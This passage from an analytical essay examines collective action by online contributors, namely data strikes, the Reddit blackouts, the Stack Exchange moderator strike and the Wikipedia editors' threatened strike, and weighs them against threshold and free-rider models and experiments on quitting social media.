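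Some people would rather not supply an AI firm at all, which makes their c negative. An isolated producer with even a mild objection stops on her own. A community member whose c is −2 waits until more than half of her peers have stopped, and she would be the first to stop only if her c were below −8. Two people with the same objection may therefore behave differently, so continuing to contribute doesn't necessarily mean that a person objects less.

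### Why the hoped-for concession drops out

The model leaves out whatever the strike might win. If the firm gives in and pays every member, including those who never joined the strike, a person gets the same payment whether she withholds or carries on, so the payment doesn't affect her choice. *A Social Custom Model of Collective Action* (Naylor, 1989) obtains this result for collective action in general. The value of the shared benefit "drops out" of the decision, leaving only the private cost and the person's concern for her reputation.

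The exception is a person whose own choice affects the result. If V is the payment and her joining raises the chance of getting it by p, she also counts p × V in favor of joining. In a large group, p is usually tiny until almost everyone has joined. In the earlier example of 1,000 phone reviewers, suppose the firm divides whatever the strikers win equally among all 1,000. If 500 are already striking, one more striker raises her own payment by about a fifth of a cent, while the thousandth raises hers by about $4.50. Among the 20 loom repairers, the eleventh striker already raises her own payment by about $66, so the hoped-for concession can motivate a small group in a way it can't a large one.

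### When people differ

The all-or-nothing result depends on everyone having the same costs. In Naylor's model, people differ in how much they care about the approval of those who take part. A person joins if her sensitivity to approval, multiplied by the share of people taking part, is at least as large as her private cost.

Suppose that the private cost of striking is 1 and that people's sensitivities are spread evenly between 0 and 6.25. A strike that starts with fewer than 20% of the group dies out, while one that starts with more grows until it reaches 80%. The remaining 20% care too little about approval to join. If the platform raises the private cost to 1.5, a strike needs 40% to get going and settles at 60%. At a cost of 1.6, no level of participation can last. If a platform increases the pressure gradually, support might slip for a while and then vanish. In a companion article,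 *Strikes, Free Riders, and Social Customs* (1989), Naylor applied the same approach to labor strikes and found that partial support can be stable in the long run.

Naylor also considered communities in which both sides lose standing with each other. There, a strike can last only if at least half the group takes part. The same holds in the illustrative model when s equals t, because the threshold becomes one half plus c/(2s). Strikers in an evenly divided forum therefore need a majority even if they lose almost nothing privately by stopping.

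*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the proportion of a group that the person would have to see join before joining too. The sociologist Mark Granovetter adapted the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling's models of residential segregation. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but he also applied the idea to strikes and expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than those with it.

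Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the riot ends with a single rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, so an observer who judged people's attitudes by the outcome would be badly wrong. For the same reason, a failed data strike is weak evidence that a forum's members were content.

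Chance can matter just as much. Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 formed at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, more than half would produce no rioters or only one, usually because nobody in the crowd was willing to start. Two forums whose members come from the same population could therefore respond quite differently to the same change in a platform's terms.

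Granovetter also let friends count for more than strangers. Suppose that 48 people in a crowd of 100 have joined, and someone with a threshold of 50% knows 20 people in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined. If each friend counts double, she sees 63 participants out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. But in his simulations, friendships did more to stop chain reactions than to start them. When he added friendships to the crowd in which everyone would have rioted, the most common result was one rioter. Adding them to the crowd with one rioter rarely raised the total above five to ten.

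### Which ties help a strike spread

Other sociologists asked which patterns of ties make joint action more likely. In *Social Networks and Collective Action*, Marwell, Oliver and Prahl (1988) used the example of a city that orders its employees to live within its limits. The 400 employees who live outside would all gain from an exemption, but each would prefer to let the others campaign for it. In the simulations, an organizer asks people she knows to agree that either all of them will contribute or none will.

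Groups with more ties did better, as expected. More surprisingly, for a given number of ties, groups did better when a few people held most of them. An organizer who knows half the group can choose the members with the most to contribute, while one who knows only ten people must choose from those ten. Oliver and Marwell (2001) later stressed in *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?* that this result depends on the assumption that organizers can identify the biggest contributors.

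That assumption is fairly realistic for a forum where a few members write much of the useful material and a moderator knows who they are. On a shopping site, probably only the company knows its reviewers that well. The simulations show how ties help an organizer, and they count the cost of contacting people. But they leave out the drawback that Li and colleagues describe, which is that strikers lose touch with those who refuse to join.

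*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) argues that people usually want to see several of their contacts take part before they do something that is controversial or requires sacrifice, because this makes it seem more acceptable and more likely to work. One contact, by contrast, is enough to pass on a cold or a job tip. Ties between distant parts of a network, such as one acquaintance in another forum, are therefore good for spreading news but can be poor at spreading participation.

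Centola and Macy show this with people arranged in a ring, each of whom knows the two nearest people on either side. If one participating contact is enough to persuade someone, a single extra tie across the ring creates a shortcut. If people need two, a shortcut takes three ties between the same two neighborhoods. If they need more than half of their contacts, the behavior can't spread around the ring, even if everyone knows many more neighbors. At the 75% threshold in the illustrative model, a strike couldn't spread around such a ring by example, so its organizers would have to get many people to stop at once.

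Additional contacts can even make people less likely to strike. If only participants influence others, a new contact can do no harm, but Centola and Macy point out that the effect can reverse when non-participants also have influence. Suppose someone has four friends, two of whom are on strike. If she makes four new friends who all carry on, the share on strike falls from a half to a quarter. Social cost works this way because a striker may lose touch with anyone who carries on. Li and colleagues' advice to build communities among isolated producers could therefore backfire if most of the people who join have no interest in a strike.

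### Coordination and free-riding

Two problems can keep people working when all of them would prefer a successful strike. In a coordination problem, which game theorists call an assurance game, each person would stop if she were sure that enough others would. In a free-rider problem, the kind Olson described, each person would rather carry on even if everyone else stopped. In the illustrative model, identical people have a coordination problem if t is greater than c, and a free-rider problem if c is greater than t.

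A group's problem also depends on how the result changes as more people take part. In *A Theory of the Critical Mass*, Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985) distinguished two patterns. When the first contributions achieve the most, a few people may provide the benefit while everyone else does nothing. When later contributions achieve more, a few people have to take on the burden of starting, but their efforts can draw in many others. Oliver and Marwell add that the second pattern favors inaction at first but allows people to solve the problem by agreement.

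Strikes by people who can easily replace one another follow the second pattern. In the phone example, the first 900 strikers cost the firm 8.1 and the last 100 cost it about 91. Giving data to a competitor follows the first pattern because the earliest contributions help the competitor most, so a small group of enthusiasts might be enough without the rest of the community.

Conditional pledges suit a coordination problem. Each member promises to stop on a certain date if, say, 80% of the group makes the same promise. Until then everyone carries on, so nobody has to stop first. The condition has to be set above the participation threshold. In the illustrative model, a pledge that takes effect at 60% starts a strike that soon collapses, while one that takes effect at 80% starts a strike that can last and grow. The people who sign also need to be one another's peers. If 80% of a site's users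 sign but a member's own ten friends do not, she still has little company when she stops.

Early signers of a pledge to withhold data may face retaliation if the platform can see their names, so an organizer might keep the list secret until enough people have signed. Someone also has to check that signers withhold their data, which is easier with public posts than with private searches.

A pledge does little about free-riding, because each signer does better by breaking her promise once the strike begins. Rewards for strikers or penalties for everyone else can change that. Suppose c is 5 in the illustrative model, while s is still 8 and t still 4. Nobody would then join even a unanimous strike. A reward worth 2 to each striker brings the threshold down to about 92%, so the group would need both the reward and a pledge. Isolated producers wouldn't need a pledge, because if refusing causes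 someone 10 cents' worth of trouble, a reward of 11 cents is enough whatever the others do.

But somebody has to provide the reward, and each member would rather leave that to others too. Oliver and Marwell describe this as a second-order version of the original problem. They also cite Oliver's earlier finding that rewards are more efficient when a few people can provide the benefit for everyone, and punishments when everyone has to take part. An organizer has to reward every participant, but she has to punish hardly anyone if the threat works. A strike of phone reviewers needs almost all of them to join, which favors punishment. Friends can punish one another simply by being disappointed, while strangers have few ways to do so.

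Experiments suggest that people free-ride less than this reasoning implies. Oliver and Marwell describe studies in which high school students could put money into a fund that the researchers doubled and divided equally among the whole group. The students contributed much more than economic theory predicted, though less than would have been best for the group. Of the groups tested, only graduate students in economics behaved as Olson's theory predicted. So some isolated producers would probably join a strike if they had to give up only a little, even with nobody watching.

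### Quitting alone and quitting together

The best measurements of how peers affect the cost of quitting come from experiments on social media. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, published in the *American Economic Review*, studied more than 1,000 American college students. They asked users of TikTok and Instagram to put a price on four weeks without their accounts in three situations:

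1. The student deactivates her account while everyone else carries on.
2. She decides whether to deactivate after the researchers have offered all participating students at her university money to do so.
3. She decides whether all participating students, including herself, will deactivate.

The students had a reason to answer honestly. A computer would later draw an amount at random, and a student selected for the study would receive that offer only if her earlier answers implied she would accept it. If she asked for more than she needed, she could therefore miss out on a deal she wanted.

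Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, summarize the published results. Drafts from 2023 give slightly different amounts.

| Average for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| **Quitting alone** | Would need to receive $55 | Would need to receive $47 |
| **Quitting when the others have been asked to quit** | Would need to receive $39 | Would need to receive $37 |
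| **Everyone quits** | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Students required less money to quit when other students were quitting too, $16 less for TikTok and $10 less for Instagram. This supports Li and colleagues' premise that people lose more by stopping when their peers carry on. The full effect of peers is probably larger, because some of the other students would have refused the offer and students also had friends elsewhere. Instagram users estimated that fellow college students made up about 60% of their mutual friends on the platform.

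The third situation shows that many people use a product they would prefer nobody around them used. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone to quit. When the researchers asked users who would rather the platform didn't exist why they stayed, the most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok. The students weren't simply hostile to technology, because they placed a positive value on navigation apps even when everyone would have to give them up.

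The results are less encouraging for conditional pledges. According to Bursztyn and colleagues' 2024 draft, 8% of TikTok users would have quit alone without payment, and 28% would have done so once the others had been asked to quit too. For Instagram, the share rose from 14% to 31%. Most students still wanted money, even though the researchers had told them to expect about 90% of students to comply. Bursztyn and colleagues infer that helping people coordinate might not be enough to get them off the platforms. Some may enjoy being among the few who still have access. If so, they would stay even if the others left, and the problem would be closer to free-riding. Some of the researchers have since founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups to take breaks from social media together, though they call it an open question whether many people will adopt such schemes.

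No mass deactivation took place, because the researchers had promised one only at a university where they recruited two thirds of the students, and they never reached that share. Students in the Instagram study put the chance of reaching it at 45% on average, so they had reason to answer seriously. But only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who declined may have valued their accounts more than those who agreed.

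The dollar amounts also can't be used to estimate the social cost of a data strike. The students were young Americans putting a price on a form of entertainment, and quitting meant giving up the whole service. A forum member who withholds her posts can still read other people's, so she gives up less, but she may care more about her standing there than a student does about hers on TikTok. The students also had no cause to defend, so they had little reason to blame a classmate who stayed. Strikers in a dispute over AI training would have a reason to blame people who kept contributing, and their disapproval might persuade some who wouldn't withhold their data just because others were doing so.

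## Strikes and blackouts by online communities

Members of online communities have stopped work together in real disputes, whereas no mass deactivation took place in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment. Moderators on Reddit closed thousands of forums in 2015 and again in 2023, and volunteers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, went on strike in 2023. Wikipedia editors threatened to strike in 2026. These groups mostly wanted to change a platform and then go back to work on it. Their disputes therefore test two of Li and colleagues' premises: that community members can use their ties to organize, and that people suffer socially if they stop while their peers carry on.

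Strikes and blackouts by online communities are rare. In a 2016 post for the research blog Social Media Collective, J. Nathan Matias wrote that he knew of only four times that users had acted together against a major American platform. Two were lawsuits. In one of them, volunteers who had led communities on AOL claimed unpaid wages and settled for $15 million. The other two were a 2008 strike by writers at the political site Daily Kos and the 2015 Reddit blackout.

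### The Reddit blackout of 2015

Volunteers moderate Reddit's forums, called subreddits, and can make a subreddit private, so that outsiders can't read it, or stop people from posting in it. In July 2015, Reddit abruptly dismissed Victoria Taylor, an employee who had worked closely with moderators. The Society Pages (2015), a sociology site, described her unexplained dismissal as a rallying point for already unhappy users. The blackout began late on Thursday, July 2, and most of the closed subreddits had reopened by Friday afternoon.

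*Going Dark* (Matias, 2016) reports that moderators of 2,278 subreddits joined a blackout against Reddit, which cut millions of readers off from major parts of the site. The moderators wanted the company to coordinate better with them and give them better tools. The dispute had nothing to do with AI.

Closing a subreddit is an unusual kind of strike because a few moderators decide for everyone, including members who oppose the protest or have never heard of it. Nobody can post once it closes, so the community skips the stage in the threshold model where early strikers find themselves alone and give up. Moderators still have to guess whether other subreddits will close. A blackout hides old posts and prevents new ones, but it doesn't affect copies people have already made.

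Reddit responded quickly to the protest. According to *Going Dark*, the protest convinced the company to negotiate over the moderators' demands, and Matias wrote in his blog post that the moderators had succeeded. But when moderators protested again eight years later, *The Reddit blackout is over but the protest isn’t* pointed out that Reddit had been promising better moderation tools for years. The company had evidently been slow to deliver them after the 2015 protest.

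### Which subreddits joined in 2015

Matias was already working with moderators and collecting data when the blackout began. He interviewed 13 moderators for 90 minutes each, and read public statements from more than 200 subreddits that joined and discussions in many that didn't. He then posted his hypotheses on Reddit and worked with users to find statistical models that they considered a fair account of the blackout. The models covered 52,735 subreddits active at the time, about 4% of which took part.

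That percentage understates the effect on readers. Matias's earlier analysis of the 20,000 largest subreddits, *Moderator Solidarity on Reddit* (2015), found that subreddits with more subscribers were considerably more likely to close. The later study found that subreddits were also more likely to join if they had more moderators, or if moderating them involved more work or more risk.

Isolated subreddits were less likely to join the blackout. Moderators who took part in "metareddits", which are subreddits about Reddit itself, were more likely to close their own subreddits. Both findings support the premise that people use existing ties to organize, but they concern ties between communities, whereas Li and colleagues mostly discuss ties within one. Members of a close community, such as a knitting subreddit, might agree among themselves easily, but if they had little contact with the rest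 of Reddit, they would be less likely to know anyone planning a protest.

Ties between communities could also keep subreddits open. Some groups of allied subreddits decided together whether to take part, and Matias observed several groups that declined. One would expect this from Centola and Macy's work when people who stay out also have influence.

Subreddits were less likely to join the protest if their moderators were especially active there. This fits the premise about social loss, since a moderator who talks to members every day gives up more by closing the subreddit than one who only removes spam. A moderator with friends in many other subreddits but few in her own would be the most likely to join, because she would hear about the protest and lose little by joining.

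There are other explanations. A moderator who is active in her subreddit may know how much its members rely on it and keep it open for their sake. She may also spend less time on the rest of Reddit and so care less about how the company treats moderators. And her loss from closing her subreddit doesn't shrink when other subreddits close, so by the test in the previous section it isn't strictly a social cost of withholding while peers carry on. The finding is in the direction that Li and colleagues' argument predicts, but it doesn't measure the cost they describe. The protest was also mostly over in a day, which gave even the most sociable moderator little time to lose touch with anyone.

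### The Reddit blackout of 2023

The second blackout was connected to AI. According to TechHQ's *Reddit protests cause blackouts onsite*, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told the New York Times in April 2023 that Reddit's data was "really valuable" and that the company didn't need to give all of that value to some of the world's largest companies for free. Reddit then announced that from July 1 it would charge heavy users of its application programming interface (API), which lets outside programs request posts and comments. AI firms could use the API to collect training data.

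Independent apps for reading Reddit used the same channel. The Associated Press' *Reddit is grappling with a user protest* (2023) reported that the developer of one of them, Apollo, estimated the charges would cost him about $20 million a year. Apollo and another popular app, Reddit Is Fun, announced that they would shut down. Many moderators relied on such apps to remove spam and abuse, and some blind users needed them because Reddit's own app didn't work with their screen readers. TechHQ suspected that Reddit wanted to get rid of competing apps at least as much as it wanted to charge AI firms.

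Moderators planned in a subreddit called r/ModCoord to close their communities in protest for 48 hours from June 12. Nearly 9,000 subreddits took part, some with tens of millions of subscribers. More than 300 pledged to stay closed until Reddit met their demands, and according to the Associated Press, more than 4,000 were still closed on June 16.

The moderators mainly wanted Reddit to lower its charges for data access so that the apps could survive. They were not demanding payment for users or limits on AI training. They shared an interest with the AI firms, since both would have gained from cheaper access. A user who wanted AI firms to pay for her posts might reasonably have supported the charges and asked for a share of the money.

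Reddit went ahead with the charges despite the protest. The New Statesman (2023) reported that Huffman told employees the protest "will pass". He also said that the closed subreddits were "not going to stay offline indefinitely", even if Reddit had to find new moderators. The company wrote to moderators suggesting that it would remove them if they didn't reopen, and most of the subreddits reopened over the following weeks. Reddit kept access free for moderators' tools and for some noncommercial apps that help people with disabilities. These exemptions were the closest it came to a concession, and they may have been partly a response to complaints made before the blackout.

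The threat to replace moderators was effective partly because it put their place in their communities at risk. While a subreddit is closed, its moderator and members all lose contact with one another, but nobody takes the moderator's place. If Reddit replaces her and reopens the subreddit, the community continues without her. She loses her standing and her part in the shared work, perhaps after years of effort, and the protest loses a subreddit. A platform that controls moderators' positions can therefore create the situation Li and colleagues describe, in which one person has stopped contributing while her peers continue.

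Some communities had little part in the protest. *The Reddit Blackout*, by a researcher at the university research group GroupLens, examines 115,093 posts from r/Depression, where people seek support. It reports that the subreddit didn't join the blackout and that nobody posting there in those 48 hours mentioned it. This silence resembles the isolation that Matias found in 2015. But even moderators at the center of the planning would have had a strong reason to keep a forum for people in distress open.

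### Why the larger blackout won less

About four times as many subreddits closed in 2023 as in 2015, and many stayed closed for much longer, but the 2023 protest did not win more. This suggests that the number of participants did not decide the outcome.

The demands probably affected the outcomes. In 2015, moderators asked for tools and better communication, which would have taken some staff time and helped Reddit run the site. In 2023, they asked the company to give up income from data that it had just begun to treat as an asset, and that AI firms were soon paying for. A blackout has to do more damage to win a larger concession. Reddit also knew how long it had to wait in 2023, because moderators had announced a 48-hour limit. *The Reddit blackout is over but the protest isn't* defended fixed-length strikes as a way to show how many people are committed, but only as one step in an escalating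 campaign.

Reddit had also changed as a company. *From Volunteerism to Corporatization* (Schmitz and Samory, 2025) compares participation in the two blackouts, using data on the subreddits and the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's ideas about how groups compete for power. It describes how Reddit grew from a loosely organized niche site into a global company with standardized rules, and interprets the blackouts as signs of a growing conflict over who controls the site, as the balance of power among owners, moderators and users shifted. On this account, the moderators of 2023 faced a more determined company than their predecessors had. With only two blackouts to compare, the effect of this change is hard to separate from that of the more expensive demand.

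### The Stack Exchange strike

Stack Exchange consists of 173 sites on subjects from programming to English grammar. The largest is Stack Overflow, the programming site. Communities elect moderators, and ordinary users gain moderating powers as others vote for their posts. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, moderators banned AI-written answers because people were posting many of them, often without checking them.

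On May 29, 2023, the company privately told moderators to stop suspending people for posts that merely looked AI-written. The next day it published a policy that differed from the private one. It had also stopped publishing its "data dump", a free archive of the network's questions and answers, and was planning to charge for access through its API. Moderators declared a strike on June 5.

*AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) is based on an analysis of 2,070 messages from the network's policy forum and interviews with 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. Hanlin Li, who developed the argument about isolated and connected producers, also worked on this study, so it isn't fully independent of that argument. Most interviewees had been on the network for many years, and newcomers may have seen the strike differently.

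The interviewees traced the strike to older grievances. Several mentioned 2019, when the company removed a well-known moderator called Monica without warning and other moderators resigned in protest. One former moderator thought that the same AI problem wouldn't have caused a strike in 2015, when people still trusted the company. Members of this long-lived community could thus draw on shared memories as well as personal ties. In *Special thanks to Mithical*, one of the organizers recalls that they also "dug up and polished" the program they had used for an open letter during the 2019 dispute.

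Moderators first discussed the strike in a private channel on Discord, a chat service that Stack Exchange doesn't control. They then published an open letter, explained the dispute on the policy forum and opened a public Discord space for other users. About 120 serving moderators, a little under a quarter of the network's total, signed the letter, along with hundreds of other people. Most of these moderators signed on the first day. Because they had planned in private, few of them had to be seen striking alone.

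Striking moderators stopped handling spam, complaints and AI-written answers, and many users stopped asking questions, answering them and voting. The moderators' refusal probably did more damage. New contributions to Stack Overflow had already fallen sharply after ChatGPT's release, so the company might not have noticed a further drop for some time, but it would notice unhandled spam within hours. One moderator told Wu and colleagues that a small site could manage for five days without moderators, but that Stack Overflow's queues of posts awaiting review would fill up immediately.

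Striking also did little harm to the participants' social ties, because they could still talk on Discord and argue on the policy forum while refusing to moderate. This supports the point that social ties make it harder to withhold data only when people maintain those ties through the activity they are withholding. Having a separate channel also helped because, according to the strikers, the company was keeping posts about the strike off the site's featured list.

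The same arrangement left some people less informed. Wu and colleagues found that background, such as what had happened to Monica, tended to circulate among the moderators before it reached other users. One user they interviewed learned about the earlier dispute only by following links from posts about the strike, and then decided to support the strike.

### What Stack Exchange conceded

The strikers elected three representatives, who negotiated with three company employees on a private Discord server. The two sides reached an agreement on August 2, and the strike ended on August 7, nine weeks after it began. In a poll of moderators, 50 voted to end the strike and none voted to continue.

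The company agreed that moderators could delete a post that showed one strong sign of AI authorship or several weaker ones. It also promised moderators at least seven business days to comment on any binding policy for the whole network, and publicly committed to providing the data dump, the API and a public search tool to the community for free.

The commitment on data left the terms for AI firms open to dispute. DevClass, a technology news site, reported that companies building AI models would have to pay for access. Some members considered this inappropriate because they had published their answers under a license that lets anyone reuse them with credit. One interviewee told Wu and colleagues that many contributors did not mind the company making money from commercial users, but objected to researchers and other potential users losing free access to the archive. Contributors also wanted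 credit from AI firms, which the company could not provide by itself.

The agreement was difficult for the moderators to enforce. If they found that the company had broken it, the company would have to reverse its action and apologize publicly. Under the provisional rules, at least 20% of the 541 moderators had to vote, and 90% of those voting had to find against the company. To impose a greater penalty, the moderators would have to strike again. In the discussion recorded in *Timeline for Moderation strike* (2023), one user called the rhetoric nice but said the real test would be what happened in practice.

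Some contributors still distrusted the company and put more of their effort into other projects. Others shared copies of the data dump among themselves, so that the company couldn't withdraw it completely. In 2024, the company moved the dump from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, to its own site, where people could still download it, but only if they agreed not to train large language models with it.

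### Deleting answers alone

Stack Overflow users came closest to a data strike over AI training in May 2024, when the site announced a partnership that gave OpenAI access to its content. Some users objected and tried to remove their answers. The site doesn't let people delete an answer that the questioner has accepted, so some replaced the text with a protest message. Moderators restored the originals and suspended several accounts. One user said this happened within an hour and that his suspension lasted seven days.

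These users belonged to a connected community but acted much as isolated producers would, with no joint plan, representatives or agreed demand. The company kept the earlier versions, so it could undo their changes, and the license they had accepted didn't let them withdraw permission. OpenAI lost nothing, and the partnership continued.

The people who restored the answers included volunteer moderators, whose colleagues had been on strike a year before. They weren't necessarily in favor of the partnership, but they treated the removal of answers as damage to shared work, because a programmer with a broken database still wants the answer that solved the problem in 2014. The suspensions are therefore an example of active contributors punishing a peer who withholds data, but the punishment was for destroying a public resource. Someone who stopped writing new answers would have broken no rule,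 and probably few people would have noticed.

### The strike that Wikipedia editors threatened

On May 20, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, announced that it was disbanding its Community Tech team, five engineers and one manager who built tools that volunteer editors had asked for. Some team members had reportedly been helping to form a staff union, Wiki Workers United, and editors suspected that this was the real reason for the decision. The Foundation denied this and said that a single team couldn't handle the variety of requests, according to *Wikipedia editors plot strike and banner sabotage after Wikimedia layoffs* (Page, 2026).

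Wikipedia editor Tamzin Hadasa Kelly started a petition whose signers said they were willing to take collective action, possibly including a strike, if the union asked them to. More than 700 editors soon signed (Sato, 2026, *Hundreds of prolific Wikipedia editors are threatening to go on strike*), and by late June more than 1,100 had signed (Sheera, 2026, *Wikipedia Workers in the UK Move to Unionise Amid Feud Over Sackings*).

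By September, the Communications Workers of America, the larger union that the American staff later joined, had counted over 2,000 signers of petitions supporting the staff and credited them with more than 15 million edits. The first 700 or so had made nearly 10 million edits, about 14,000 each, while the rest averaged about 4,000. The two counts may not cover exactly the same petitions, but they suggest that the most active editors signed early. Those editors are the hardest to replace and probably have the most friends on the site.

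Under Kelly's version of the strike, editors would stop all work except removing the worst material, such as harassment, personal information and invented claims about living people, and would leave ordinary vandalism and spam alone. Others suggested blocking donation banners, which would have pressured the Foundation without harming the articles. One signer quoted by Sheera was willing to go further and "let the vandals in if that's what it takes".

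A forum post by HobbitFoot reproduces what appears to be the strike proposal. Nobody would block editors who kept working, but strikers could urge them to join and impose "social consequences" on those who refused. For example, strikers might announce that after the strike they wouldn't review articles that strikebreakers had nominated for Wikipedia's quality awards. This threat could matter to editors who want those awards, because they need colleagues to review their work, but not to someone who only stops by to correct typos. In terms of the earlier model, the organizers were proposing to make continuing to edit less attractive.

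Waiting for the union to call the strike also reduced each editor's risk of being the first to stop work. Editors could sign and keep editing, knowing that everyone else would receive the same signal. But nobody could be sure how many would stop when it came, since signing a petition is much easier than leaving a favorite article to vandals for a month.

There is no sign that the union called a strike or that the editors held one. The American staff asked for recognition in July, and the Wikimedia Foundation said it would recognize the union only if they won an official election. By then, more than 1,100 editors had signed a letter of support, according to 404 Media's *Wikimedia Will Not Voluntarily Recognize Union a Supermajority of Its Workers Want*. The staff then voted 158 to 14 for the union, with 81% turnout, according to Wiki Workers United (2026). In Britain, a dispute over which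 employees the union would represent went to arbitration in October, according to the union's own account, *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (Wiki Workers United, 2026).

The union thanked the volunteers, whose petition may have encouraged some employees. But the threat didn't persuade the Foundation to recognize the union voluntarily, and the staff won recognition through a legal right that the volunteers don't have. The editors' other main demand was that the Foundation restore the jobs, and there is no indication that it did.

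The dispute was with the Foundation, not with AI firms, although some later accounts describe it as a strike against AI. KQED's *Staff of San Francisco-Based Wikipedia Demand Union Recognition, Raise Concerns Over AI* (2026) reported that staff wanted more say in how the Foundation uses AI. A strike would also have affected AI firms, because chatbots and AI search summaries draw on Wikipedia. An editor told Sato that the first gaps would appear in breaking news, where volunteers wouldn't create the articles.

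### What separated the protests that won concessions

| Protest | What people withheld | Main demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reddit, 2015** | Access to 2,278 subreddits, mostly for about a day | Better tools and communication | Negotiations and promises |
| **Reddit, 2023** | Access to nearly 9,000 subreddits, for two days or longer | Lower charges for apps | Charges went ahead |
| **Stack Exchange, 2023** | Moderation, questions, answers and votes for nine weeks | Control over AI-written posts; a say in policy; free data | Written agreement on all three |
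| **Stack Overflow, 2024** | Past answers, individually | None agreed; opposition to the OpenAI partnership | Answers restored, accounts suspended |
| **Wikipedia, 2026** | Nothing, but editors threatened to stop most editing | Jobs restored, staff union recognized | No voluntary recognition; staff won an election |

The two successful protests interrupted work that the platform needed every day and asked for things it could grant without losing much income. Stack Exchange had reason to want clean sites and an available archive, and it kept its plans to charge AI firms. The Reddit moderators of 2023 also interrupted daily work, but they wanted a concession that the company considered too expensive. The Stack Overflow users of 2024 withheld old answers that the company could restore in minutes.

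Stack Exchange's strikers may also have benefited from having representatives. They elected three people to discuss terms with the company, and members then voted on the result. Thousands of separate subreddits have no such group for a company to negotiate with, and a partial concession might satisfy some moderators while others kept their subreddits closed. But the Stack Exchange strikers also held out for longer and made a demand that would cost the company less to meet, and five disputes are too few to show which of these advantages was decisive.

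The disputes support the premise that existing ties help people organize, if organizing a minority is enough to count. About 4% of active subreddits closed in 2015, and under a quarter of Stack Exchange's moderators signed the strike letter. These minorities had influence beyond their numbers because they could close a forum or let spam pile up. An ordinary member has no such power, even if she writes excellent answers that an AI firm wants.

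Nobody measured strikers' social losses, such as friendships or standing, and the people who might have lost most may never have joined. Blackouts stopped everyone in a subreddit together, and Stack Exchange's strikers could still talk to each other on Discord. Both would have reduced these losses, which may be one reason the protests happened at all.

None of the protesters made an AI firm their main opponent, and none won a payment for data. They had influence over the organizations that depended on their daily work. AI firms depend on that work only indirectly. When Stack Exchange's volunteers stopped work for nine weeks, the company had to deal with the spam, but an AI firm could keep training on the about 15 years of answers it had already copied.

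## Leaving a platform as a group

Community members who have given up on changing a platform can leave it together. Li and colleagues want to make this easier, since people who take their community with them can act on their objections without losing their friends.

In a data strike, people only have to stop contributing, but to leave as a group they must also agree on where to go. If they succeed, the platform loses their future posts and the visitors those posts would have attracted, but it usually keeps their old posts. Fiesler and Dym (2020), in *Moving Across Lands*, surveyed long-time fans who write and share stories based on existing books, films and shows. Most of those who had stopped using a site still had their work on it, and only 20% of LiveJournal users had deleted their accounts. If everyone leaves a forum with ten years of posts, its archive a year later is only about 9% smaller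 than it would otherwise be.

### How many people carry out a threat to leave

In the dispute behind the 2023 blackout, many people said they would quit Reddit if they lost the independent apps they used to read it. *Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, 2025) examined what they did, using data from January to November 2023. Reddit's data doesn't show which app a person uses, so the researchers collected 5.4 million comments by the 9,125 people who had posted in subreddits about six of the apps. They also searched for users who had publicly threatened to leave and checked the results by hand. They compared the months before the June protests with the months after the apps shut down on July 1.

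| Daily average | February–May | August–November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **App users who were active** | 3,263 | 2,548 | −22% |
| **Comments by app users** | 17,404 | 14,610 | −16% |
| **Active users who had threatened to leave** | 75 | 41 | −45% |
| **Active users in ten popular subreddits** | 127,200 | 126,725 | Not significant |

Waltenberger and colleagues conclude that 22% of the app users left for good, that 45% of those who threatened to leave did so, and that the shutdown had no discernible effect on Reddit's overall activity.

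The first two percentages are falls in daily activity, so they also reflect people who stayed but posted on fewer days. Counting only the people who left around the time of the shutdown gives a lower figure of about 8%. Of the sample, 331 people made their last comment on June 30, and another 4% stopped in the next two weeks. The 22% may overstate how many people left because of the shutdown, since some would have left anyway. Before the shutdown, about six members of the sample made their last comment each day, which would add up to more than 1,100 in six months.

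The finding about overall activity comes from the ten subreddits most popular with the app users, such as r/politics and r/AskReddit. A small subreddit could have lost its best contributors without affecting those numbers.

Activity fell about twice as much among people who had threatened to leave as among app users in general, so the threats partly predicted what people did. But a company that received 1,000 such threats could expect to keep more than half of the people who made them. Reddit also had little reason to fear losing the rest. The independent apps didn't show its advertisements, so it lost no advertising income when a user quit along with her app, and it gained some when a user switched to the official app. Waltenberger and colleagues estimate that Reddit gained $16–18 million a year from these switches. A user who quit also stopped writing posts that Reddit could sell to AI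 firms, but it had plenty of other people's posts to sell.

Waltenberger and colleagues suspect that moderators had made the discontent look larger than it was, and that many users never cared much about the apps. That may be right, but users who did care could also have stayed because they had no good alternative. They kept every community they belonged to by downloading the official app. The threats were also mostly personal announcements, with no common date or destination. A threat would be more credible from members of a forum that had already set up a new site and begun posting there, and the 45% figure is weak evidence of how many of them would leave.

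### Moves to Voat and other rivals

Reddit's users had plenty of destinations to choose from in the summer of 2015, when the company banned several communities for harassment and then dismissed the employee whose departure set off the first blackout. Newell, Jurgens and colleagues (2016), in *User Migration in Online Social Networks*, studied 21 similar sites that Reddit users had suggested as alternatives. They matched accounts across sites by looking for the same unusual username, and divided the people they found into three groups:

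- 1,895 "migrants", who were more active on the alternatives than on Reddit for at least two weeks
- 7,289 "dual citizens", who kept using an alternative for more than a week but didn't consistently prefer it
- 11,176 "tourists", who posted on an alternative in a single burst and never returned

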